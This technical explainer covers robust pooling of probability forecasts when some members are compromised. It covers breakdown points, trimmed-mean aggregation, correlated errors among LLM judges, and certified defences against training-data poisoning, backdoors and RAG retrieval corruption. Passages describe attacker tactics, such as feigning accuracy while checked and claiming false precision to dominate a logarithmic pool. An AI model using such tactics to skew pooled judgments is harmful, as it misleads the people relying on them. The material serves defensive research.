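# Pooling Predicted Distributions When Some Models Are Miscalibrated or Compromised

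## Pooling predicted distributions: terms and a running example

Pooling means combining several predictions of the same thing into one. Here, each prediction is a probability distribution. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow's temperature spreads probability over the possible values instead of naming a single one. A pooling rule is a function that turns several such distributions into one, and each model, human forecaster or copy of a model that supplies a distribution is a member of the pool. Meteorologists, economists and epidemiologists routinely pool forecasts. Machine-learning engineers also pool predictions when they train several models for one task and combine the outputs.

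Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who visited a weight-judging competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 estimates of an ox's weight was remarkably close to the actual weight. Galton himself recommended the median, the middle estimate when all are sorted by size, which was within nine pounds of the actual weight. Forecasters still disagree about whether the average or the median does better. Galton's crowd was presumably trying to estimate the weight correctly, and choosing between the average and the median is a different problem when one of the estimates may come from someone who wants the answer to be wrong.

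A compromised member is one that may report anything, know what the others report, and collude with other compromised members. Distributed-systems researchers call such a participant Byzantine. An attacker may have altered it, or it may have failed by accident. A rule that withstands attacks also withstands such failures.

### The forms in which predictions arrive

A classifier outputs a vector of class probabilities, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. For a numerical quantity, the most general form is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), which gives the probability that the outcome is at most x. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses CDFs throughout because they cover continuous quantities, counts, yes-or-no events and mixed cases. Rainfall is a mixed case because there is some probability of exactly zero rain, and the remaining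 probability is spread over positive amounts.

The quantile function Q is the inverse of the CDF. If Q(0.9) = 30, the member gives a probability of 0.9 to outcomes of 30 or less. Many forecasters report only a few quantiles, often those at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent, and don't specify how far the tails extend beyond the lowest and highest of these.

Other members provide samples, such as the results of a thousand simulation runs. One can treat such a batch as a distribution with a probability of 1/1000 on each draw, which is the starting point of *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024). A user can also draw samples from a generative model, and can often find the probability it gives to a particular output. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each fragment of text given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities over a passage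 is the probability of the whole passage. Nobody can list all possible passages, so a user can find the probabilities of chosen passages but not the full distribution.

### Three kinds of average

Give each member i a weight wᵢ, with no weight negative and all of them summing to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the members' probabilities:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The same formula applies to class probabilities, densities and CDFs. The result is a mixture, so sampling from it means picking a member at random according to the weights, then drawing from that member. Its mean is the weighted average of the members' means. Wang and colleagues give its variance as the weighted average of the members' variances plus the weighted average of the squared differences between their means and the pooled mean, so disagreement among the members widens the pooled prediction.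 According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), the linear pool with equal weights is hard to outperform in practice.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities or densities instead:

log p(x) = w₁ log p₁(x) + … + wₙ log pₙ(x) − log Z

The constant Z rescales the result to sum or integrate to 1, so the logarithmic pool is a normalised weighted geometric mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one member assigns two outcomes probabilities of (0.001, 0.999) and another assigns them (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75) and the logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97). For two outcomes, logarithmic pooling averages the members' log-odds. The first outcome's log-odds are about −6.9 for the first member and 0 for the second, and the average of −3.45 corresponds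 to a probability of 0.03.

Low probabilities therefore count for much more under the logarithmic pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. The linear pool gives Bed 3 a probability of 49.98 per cent, and the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6 per cent. Those figures arise if one forecaster gives the three beds 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98 per cent and the other gives them 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 per cent. Each forecaster nearly rules out a different bed, and neither rules out Bed 3. Wang and colleagues use "logarithmic" for a different pool, which takes the geometric mean of CDFs rather than operating on densities as defined above.

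Quantile averaging works along the other axis:

Q(t) = w₁Q₁(t) + … + wₙQₙ(t), for every probability level t between 0 and 1

Quantile averaging averages the values that the models' distributions assign to a given probability, whereas the linear pool averages the probabilities they assign to a given value. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two under equal weights and found that they have the same mean, but quantile averaging gives a lower variance. Quantile averaging also preserves shape, so averaging the quantiles of normal distributions yields a normal distribution, while their linear pool can have several peaks.

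Two equally weighted members are enough to show how the pooling rules differ. The first predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1. The second predicts a normal distribution with mean 4, with an SD of 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

| Pool | Result when the second SD is 1 | Result when the second SD is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | mean 2, SD 2.24, two peaks | mean 2, SD 2.55 |
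| Logarithmic | mean 2, SD 1 | mean 0.8, SD 1.26 |
| Quantile averaging | mean 2, SD 1 | mean 2, SD 1.5 |

The logarithmic pool is pulled more strongly towards members that predict narrower distributions. This is sensible when a narrow distribution reflects better information, but harmful when it reflects overconfidence.

Which average is practical depends on the form of the reports. If the reports are equal-sized batches of samples, merging them gives the equally weighted linear pool. Sorting each batch instead, then averaging the lowest draws, the second lowest, and so on, gives the quantile average. If the reports are generative models, the linear pool is easy to sample from, but the logarithmic pool requires the normalizing constant Z, which is a sum over every possible output.

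### Distance between two distributions

We need a distance between distributions to say that one member is far from the rest. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least effort needed to turn one distribution of mass into another. The idea began with an eighteenth-century problem about moving a pile of earth into a pit. W1 is the least average distance the mass has to travel, and W2 is the square root of the least average squared distance.

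In general, finding the cheapest way to move the mass is an optimisation problem. On the number line the answer is simple: keep the order, so that the lowest one per cent of one distribution goes to the lowest one per cent of the other, and so on upwards. With quantile functions Q₁ and Q₂ this gives

W1 = ∫₀¹ |Q₁(t) − Q₂(t)| dt

W2 = √( ∫₀¹ (Q₁(t) − Q₂(t))² dt )

W1 also equals the area between the two CDFs. For two normal distributions, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) gives the formula W2² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where m is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the standard deviations are equal, both W1 and W2 reduce to the gap between the means. Because W2 squares distances, it is more sensitive than W1 to a small amount of mass far away. If one per cent of a distribution moves by 100 units and the rest stays in place, W1 is 1 but W2 is 10. Wu also points out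 that the quantile formulas have no direct counterpart in higher dimensions.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

A member is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 30 per cent of the days to which it gives a 0.3 probability of rain. For predictions of a number, the usual check is the probability integral transform, which evaluates the member's CDF at the value that occurred. Over many predictions, the results for a calibrated member are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An overconfident member has too many results near the ends, because outcomes fall in its tails too often. Gneiting and Ranjan use the variance of these results to measure whether the predictions have the right spread. An even distribution between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so a larger variance means the predictions are too narrow and a smaller one means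 they are too wide. Suppose a member predicts a normal distribution with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the outcome's standard deviation is 2. Its 90 per cent intervals then contain the outcome only about 59 per cent of the time.

A forecast can be calibrated and still say little about the case at hand. Gneiting and Ranjan consider an outcome that is normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ itself varies from case to case as a standard normal variable. A forecaster who knows μ predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who knows only the long-run record predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. Both are calibrated, but the first forecaster's predictions are sharper, meaning more concentrated. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, not on the outcomes, and is desirable only if the predictions are calibrated.

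A scoring rule grades both at once by comparing a predicted distribution with the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster obtains the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log score is the logarithm of the probability or density that the member gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns −0.76 and reporting 0.5 earns −0.69. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole CDF:

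CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the outcome and 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at y, so the CRPS measures how far the CDF lies from that of a perfect prediction, and lower is better. As a miss gets larger, the log score can worsen much faster than the CRPS. If a member predicts a standard normal distribution and the outcome is 10, the log score is about −51 and the CRPS about 9.4. If the outcome is 20, the log score falls to about −201, while the CRPS roughly doubles.

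### Noise, miscalibration and lies

Random error differs from member to member and has no preferred direction, so averaging is the right way to reduce it. If five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. The median reduces the error slightly less, to 0.54 if the errors are normally distributed.

Miscalibration is systematic. An overconfident member's distributions are consistently too narrow, and a biased member's are consistently too high or too low. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the members share, but an analyst with enough past outcomes can detect it and shift the reports to compensate, or widen them if they are too narrow. However, Wang and colleagues warn that the degree of miscalibration is hard to assess and may vary considerably between forecasts and over time.

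Deliberate misreporting can leave no trace. A compromised member can report accurately while anyone is checking, earn a high weight, and then misreport on the one occasion that matters. It can also tailor the false report to the pooling rule. If the rule is the mean of five numbers and the four sound members report 8, 9, 10 and 11, an attacker who controls the fifth can make the mean 50 by reporting 212. Averaging reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel, but the attacker computed this error from the other four reports, and the rule still gives 212 the same weight as each of them.

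A subtler attacker alters a report only slightly, keeping it within the range of honest disagreement. Nobody can then tell from the reports alone which one was altered, so a pooling rule can at best limit its effect.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians express that limit through the breakdown point, the smallest share of members whose corruption can move the pooled result arbitrarily far. Take the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, whose mean and median are both 10. Replace 12 with 1,012 and the mean jumps to 210; a larger replacement would carry it further, without end. The mean of n values therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, the figure in *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*, which here is one in five. (*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives 1/(N + 1), which is what results if the corrupted value joins N sound ones instead of replacing one of them.)

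The median stays at 10 whether the top value is 12 or 1,012. If an attacker replaces 8 and 9 with enormous numbers, the median becomes 12, which is still a value that a sound member reported. The attacker must corrupt three values to put the median anywhere, so the median's breakdown point is three in five. In larger pools the breakdown point approaches one half. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, this is the best possible among equivariant rules, meaning rules whose result shifts with the data when all the data shift. The restriction excludes useless rules such as always answering 7, which no amount of corruption can change. If the members carry different weights, a weighted median stays bounded as long as the corrupted values hold less than half of the total weight, as *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes.

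The mean and the median differ so much because they minimise different quantities. The mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data, and the median is the point with the smallest sum of plain distances. Squaring makes a value pull harder on the mean the farther away it lies, whereas every value pulls equally hard on the median, so only the number of values on each side matters. The median's definition needs only a distance, so it applies to distributions as well as numbers. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2025) uses this to define a median of distributions under W1, and that median keeps a breakdown point of about one half.

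A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited damage. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead measure how many values an attacker must change to move the result by a given amount. Changing one value can shift the median of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 by 1, and changing two can shift it by 2. If the sound values were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, changing two could shift the median by 10. An attacker can move the result further when the sound members disagree more. Measuring finite shifts also makes sense for class probabilities, which cannot move without limit because they lie between 0 and 1.

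### The running example

Five members predict the same number, and each has a weight of one fifth. Four are sound and report normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth is compromised and reports a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 11. Whoever pools the reports sees all five but has no other information about which members are sound.

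Because the widths are equal, the W1 and W2 distances between any two members both equal the gap between their means. The four sound members lie within 0.3 of one another, and the fifth lies 9.8 from the nearest of them. All three averages of the sound members alone are centred on 1.05. Including the fifth distorts each average in a different way, and the attacker could move its mean beyond 11.

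## Deciding how many members may fail, and keeping them independent

Every guarantee for a pooling rule depends on an assumption about how many members may be compromised, so it helps to write that assumption down before choosing a rule. It should include the number of members n, the largest number f that may be compromised, what information those members have before they report, and whether they can coordinate. In the running example, n = 5 and f = 1, and the compromised member has access to the pooling rule and the other four reports. If f were 2, the assumption would also have to include whether the two compromised members act together.

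The members' reports are not enough to determine f, the number of members that may fail. If four members report means near 1 and the fifth reports a mean of 11, the fifth may be compromised, or the other four may be colluding and the fifth sound. Choosing f therefore requires judging who built the members, what they have in common and who could tamper with them.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose four members predict the probability of rain, and two report 0.9 while the other two report 0.1. Either pair could be sound and the other compromised. A pooling rule receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer. An answer near 0.9 or 0.1 is badly wrong in one of the cases, and 0.5 discards the sound members' information. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of each choice are also the same in both cases.

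The argument works whenever there are at least as many attackers as sound members, because an equally large group of attackers can then report the opposite. A rule that uses only the reports therefore needs f < n/2, so tolerating one compromised member takes at least three members, and tolerating two takes at least five. Guo and Kong (2024) make the same assumption in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Information from outside the reports can show which group is sound. Guo and Kong cite a crowdsourcing result by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, in which a manager can find almost all the high-quality items using a small number of tasks that does not grow with the number of workers.

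Attackers often need to control far fewer than half the members to make two situations look identical. For example, a pool might have five members who answer yes or no, one of them compromised. The four sound members split three to one for "no" when the truth is no, and two to two when the truth is yes. If the attacker votes yes when the truth is no, and no when the truth is yes, the pool gets three no votes and two yes votes both times. Guo and Kong prove that, in general, attackers can make two situations look identical if and only if f, the number of compromised members, is at least the number of sound reports that would have to change to turn one situation into the other, ignoring who sent which report. All the sound reports would have to change if the sound members agree with one another, which gives the limit of one half, but fewer would have to change if they disagree.

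### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers who study forecast pooling use "robust" for two different guarantees. One holds even when the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know what information the honest forecasters have, and the other holds even when some reports are hostile.

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) began the work on pooling honest probabilities from experts without knowing what evidence each expert has or how the evidence overlaps. A pooling rule's regret is its expected squared error minus that of an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence, and the paper looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, so a guarantee that regret will be at most 0.25 is worthless.

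Nothing better is possible without further assumptions. Suppose each of two experts sees one coin toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each expert reports 0.5, although the two tosses together determine the outcome. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, the best rule's regret falls to about 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average. If the two experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a rule that uses the average forecast as its guess of the prior probability has a regret of 0.0260. With many such experts, the lowest regret any rule can guarantee rises back towards 0.25.

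The prior matters because experts who share it have all counted it already. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give the example of a 30 per cent prior chance of rain and two forecasters with independent evidence who both report 50 per cent. Each forecaster's evidence raises the probability from 30 to 50 per cent, so together they raise it to 70. Guo, Hartline and colleagues also computed a rule with a regret of 0.0226, almost the theoretical minimum. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reached about the same figure with an explicit formula that pools log-odds. For events that remain uncertain even when all the evidence is in, such as rain given the state of the atmosphere, their formula has a regret of 0.0255, and no rule can do better than 0.0234. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*,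 also require the pooled forecast to be calibrated.

None of these guarantees covers a member that deliberately misreports its forecast. Arieli and colleagues point out that an honest expert who reports exactly 0 or 1 is certainly right, so the pool should adopt that forecast whatever the others report. If the pool followed this advice, a compromised member could set the pooled forecast to 0 by reporting 0.

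### The best rule against hostile experts

Guo and Kong take the worst case over both the sound experts' evidence and the compromised experts' reports. In their main model, the outcome is 0 or 1, and each expert reports either "high" or "low". Every sound expert reports high with probability a when the outcome is 1 and with probability b when it is 0, but their errors may be correlated in any way consistent with these probabilities. The prior probability of outcome 1 is μ. The f compromised experts know the outcome and every sound report, and they collude. The aggregator knows only x, the number of high reports, and must turn it into a probability. Regret is the aggregator's expected loss minus the expected loss of an ideal forecaster who knows the joint distribution of evidence and outcome and receives only the sound reports.

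When the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is a trimmed mean. It discards the f lowest and f highest reports and averages the rest:

pool(x) = 0 if x ≤ f

pool(x) = (x − f)/(n − 2f) if f < x < n − f

pool(x) = 1 if x ≥ n − f

With five experts and f = 1, the pooled probabilities for zero to five high reports are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. If γ = f/n is the compromised share and ε is the chance that a sound expert is wrong, Guo and Kong's formula for the worst-case regret simplifies to

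regret = ε(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

The regret therefore depends on the share of compromised experts, not on their number. If the two outcomes are equally likely and each sound expert is right 90 per cent of the time, one attacker among five gives a regret of 0.13. The same worst-case calculation gives 0.28 for the plain mean and 0.17 for a rule that drops two reports from each end. In this example, overestimating f adds less regret than ignoring the attacker. Guo and Kong prove more generally that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in estimating f.

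The trimmed mean is optimal only up to a certain share of attackers. When the outcomes are equally likely, that limit is (1 − 2ε)/(2 − 2ε), where ε is the chance that a sound expert is wrong. The limit is 44 per cent if sound experts are right 90 per cent of the time, and 17 per cent, or one in six, if they are right 60 per cent of the time. For example, suppose five experts who are right 60 per cent of the time split three to two in favour of the right answer. An attacker who joins the losing side makes it three all, whichever answer is right. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

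Squared loss changes the rule because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. No rule does better than always answering 0.5 if the prior and the experts' accuracy are unknown, or than always answering with the prior if only the prior is known. If μ, a and b are all known, the best rule still rises in a straight line between x = f and x = n − f, but it never reaches 0 or 1. For the five experts with 90 per cent accuracy, the pooled probabilities range from 0.13 to 0.87, and the worst-case regret is 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

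When the pool must name one of several outcomes, it can remove f votes from every outcome and then follow one of the remaining votes at random. With ten votes for L, five for M, two for H and f = 3, it picks L with probability 7/9 and M with probability 2/9. This rule is optimal only when attackers are a small share of the members, always less than one divided by the number of outcomes.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The task was to decide whether a picture belonged to one chosen class. They then added compromised classifiers that always voted against the majority of the sound ones. Their rule for squared loss had the lowest regret, but a simple majority vote came close, because most of the classifiers were right about most pictures. The plain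 average got worse quickly as they added more compromised classifiers. But when they added only a few classifiers that voted at random, the plain average beat the robust rule, which gives up some accuracy to guard against a cleverer attacker.

Their negative results concern experts who report probabilities and differ in how much they know. Suppose one expert among 100 knows whether an event will happen, 98 know nothing and report 0.5, and one is compromised. The informed expert reports 1, the attacker reports 0, and nobody can tell which of the two is honest. One attacker is enough to make every rule useless, however many uninformed experts there are. With m possible outcomes, it takes m − 1 attackers. An honest majority is not enough if only a few members have the information, so the assumption should also specify how well informed the sound members are.

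### When one fault affects several members

The count so far assumes that members fail one at a time, but a single event can compromise several. Models fine-tuned from one base model can all inherit a backdoor planted in it, and models trained on the same web page can all learn the same falsehood. An input crafted to fool one model may fool others. If seven of nine members share a base model, one fault in it produces a faulty majority. If the nine are instead split evenly among three base models, the same fault compromises only three members, which a rule designed for f = 3 can withstand.

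Nobody can observe every shared cause, but several research groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second. Random choices would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

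Two models can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, even if they are not alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found more agreement than this would explain among 38 models on ten benchmarks. To predict this excess agreement from the models' writing on unrelated prompts, they measured how much shorter two answers become when compressed together instead of separately, after correcting for the characters they contain. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs of models most similar by this measure and 0.086 for the most different. Similarity of meaning did not predict it in the same way.

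Correlation reduces the number of independent opinions in a pool. If the average correlation between members' errors is ρ, then n members give an average about as precise as that of

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to language models acting as judges, which decide which of two answers is better. Their main pool consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. Across 1,133 comparisons the average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also compared different pools on the same 400 pairs of answers:

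| Pool of judges | Members | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 0.603 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.933 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.900 |
| The six above and five open-weight | 11 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 0.915 |

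GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors in the reference answers could account for part of this, since judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the reference is wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random and found little change, but they report this check for the open-weight pool, where errors are much more common. Adding weaker judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote of the three strongest was still the best.

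When members' errors are correlated, a majority vote's error rate cannot fall below a certain floor, however many members join. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this floor by assuming that each member errs when a hidden normal variable, correlated with the other members' variables, falls below a threshold. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between these variables is 0.5, the formula gives a floor of about 12 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models sorting software packages gave about as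 much information as 1.6 independent ones.

Voting does help in other settings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors were correlated weakly enough within committees of different models for majority voting to make judges more robust, including against instructions hidden in the text they were judging. The measured correlation also depends on how researchers define an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. He defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), which raises the correlation because the models share the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who always answered 0.5 would have a correlation of 1.

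These figures describe ordinary mistakes, so they don't justify substituting n_eff for n in the condition f < n/2. A low correlation on exam questions doesn't rule out one attack succeeding against several members, though a high correlation is a reason to suspect a common weakness. Reward models that share a starting model show the same problem.

### Keeping a poisoned source inside one member

Builders who train the members themselves can prevent some shared faults by giving each member different data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts, deletes or alters training examples to change what a classifier learns. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of n disjoint sets, and the builder trains one classifier on each set. The pool predicts the class with the most votes and breaks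 ties by a fixed class order. Training must be deterministic, so that a classifier whose set has not changed always gives the same vote.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one set and therefore at most one vote. That vote can at worst move from the leading class to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader has N₁ votes and the rival N₂, then r insertions or deletions leave at least N₁ − r votes for the leader and at most N₂ + r for the rival. The leader is therefore safe as long as

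r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − t)/2

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if the leader would. Rounding down and taking the smallest value over all rivals gives the certificate, the number of insertions and deletions that provably cannot change the prediction.

Suppose 11 classifiers cast seven votes for cat, three for dog and one for fox, and cat wins ties. Cat still wins if (7 − 3)/2 = 2 of its votes switch to dog, or if three switch to fox, so the certificate is 2. The worst possible result after two changes is a tie between cat and dog at five votes each, which cat wins. If dog won ties, the certificate would be 1. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different set.

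A user can compute the certificate without knowing anything about the attack, even after the data has been poisoned. Training on a clean version of the data would have produced the same prediction if that version differs from the poisoned one by no more insertions and deletions than the certificate allows. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection also covers backdoors, which have no effect until a trigger appears in the input, if the attacker can plant them only through the training data.

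Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more sets gives the attacker more votes to change, but each classifier learns from less data, and CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small samples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases this trade-off by splitting the data more finely and using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate. According to the paper, if the conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner. Statisticians split data for a similar reason when they take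 the median of posteriors computed on separate subsets.

The certificate counts individual examples, so a website that contributes 1,000 poisoned pages would reach nearly every set if the hash function scattered them. Assigning data by website or author keeps everything from one source in one set, and the same derivation then counts sources instead. The separation also has to cover everything an attacker could alter. Levine and Feizi's variant for attacks on labels alone lets every classifier learn from all the images and divides up only the labels, which is safe only if the attacker can't alter the images. Starting every classifier from the same pre-trained model would also reintroduce a common point of failure.

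Partitioning also works on documents that a model reads while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model with the question. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the passages into disjoint groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers. With eight passages in groups of two, one poisoned passage can corrupt only one of four answers. Counting votes is harder than with a classifier because correct answers can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", so RobustRAG needs special methods for combining text.

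*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead samples several subsets of the retrieved passages and combines numerical representations of their text into a single context for the model. Its default test retrieves eight passages, one of them poisoned, and draws subsets of three. Larger, overlapping subsets give the model more context, but a poisoned passage then appears in more of them. A random subset of three contains the poisoned passage 37.5 per cent of the time, and if two of the eight passages were poisoned, 64 per cent of subsets would contain at least one. Splitting the eight passages into four disjoint pairs would confine two poisoned passages to at most two of the four answers, but that is already half. Neither method helps if the language model is compromised, since it reads every group.

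## What one bad member does to an average

In the running example, the four sound members' means lie between 0.9 and 1.2, the compromised fifth member's mean is 11, and every standard deviation is 1. Including the fifth member moves the mean of each of the three averages from 1.05 to 3.04, but the averages differ in how they spread probability around that mean.

The linear pool is a mixture, so about four fifths of its probability lies near 1 and the rest near 11. Its variance is the members' own variance of 1 plus 15.85, the average squared distance of their means from the pool's mean of 3.04, so its standard deviation is about 4.1. Anyone who plots the pool will see two separate peaks and suspect a problem.

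Quantile averaging hides the disagreement among the members. Each member's quantile at level t is its mean plus z(t), the standard normal quantile, so the average is 3.04 + z(t). The pooled distribution is therefore normal with mean 3.04 and standard deviation 1. Its central 95 per cent interval, 1.08 to 5.00, narrowly excludes 1.05, the centre of the sound members' predictions.

For distributions on the real line, the quantile average is also the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the members. The squared W2 distance between two distributions is the integral, over all levels t, of the squared gap between their quantiles, so the weighted sum is smallest when the quantile at each level is the weighted average of the members' quantiles.

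The logarithmic pool of normal distributions is normal too. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give formulas for its mean m and standard deviation s:

1/s² = w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²

m = s² (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + … + wₙμₙ/σₙ²)

All five distributions here have a precision (the reciprocal of the variance) of 1, so the logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging. By contrast, the median of the five means is 1.1.

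### Gaining influence by claiming precision

The compromised member can do more damage to the logarithmic pool by reporting a smaller standard deviation, without moving its own mean. If it reports 0.1 instead of 1, its precision rises to 100, while each sound member's stays at 1. It then has 100/104, or 96 per cent, of the influence on the pooled mean, although its nominal weight is still one fifth.

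| Pool | Four sound members only | Fifth member claims SD 1 | Fifth member claims SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | mean 1.05, SD 1.01 | mean 3.04, SD 4.10 | mean 3.04, SD 4.08 |
| Quantile averaging | mean 1.05, SD 1 | mean 3.04, SD 1 | mean 3.04, SD 0.82 |
| Logarithmic | mean 1.05, SD 1 | mean 3.04, SD 1 | mean 10.6, SD 0.22 |

The smaller the standard deviation the attacker reports, the closer the logarithmic pool's mean is to the attacker's. If the attacker reports a standard deviation of 10, it has hardly any effect, and the pooled mean is 1.07.

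An uncompromised member can cause the same failure if it is overconfident. Suppose the fifth member predicts a mean of 3, and a standard deviation of 2 would match its actual errors. The logarithmic pool's mean is 1.16 if the member predicts that standard deviation, but 2.73 if it predicts 0.2 instead.

*Fusion of Gaussian Processes Predictions with Monte Carlo Sampling* (2024) uses the weights as exponents, which makes the pooled precision a weighted average of the members' precisions. *Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that multiplying the densities without weights adds the precisions instead. Koliander and colleagues explain that this product, corrected for the members' shared prior, is the right rule when the members' observations are independent given the outcome. Under attack, the unweighted product is even more overconfident than the logarithmic pool. In the running example, when the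 fifth member's stated standard deviation is 0.1, both pools have a mean of 10.6, but the product's standard deviation is only 0.098.

Choosing the weights automatically can make the problem worse. Engineers who track moving objects often use covariance intersection, which is logarithmic pooling of normal distributions. It is designed to avoid understating the uncertainty of the combined estimate when several sensors may have used the same information. According to Koliander and colleagues, its users typically choose the weights that minimise the determinant or trace of the pooled covariance matrix. For a single number, both are equal to the variance, which is smallest when all the weight goes to the member whose prediction has the smallest standard deviation. In the running example, that member is the attacker, so the pool becomes a normal distribution with mean 11 and standard deviation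 0.1.

### Vetoing an outcome

The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, so if one member gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. If four members give a flood a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it zero, the linear pool gives 0.72 and the logarithmic pool gives zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool. A veto is useful if a sound member has detected a danger that the others missed, but it also lets a compromised member force the pooled probability of an outcome to zero.

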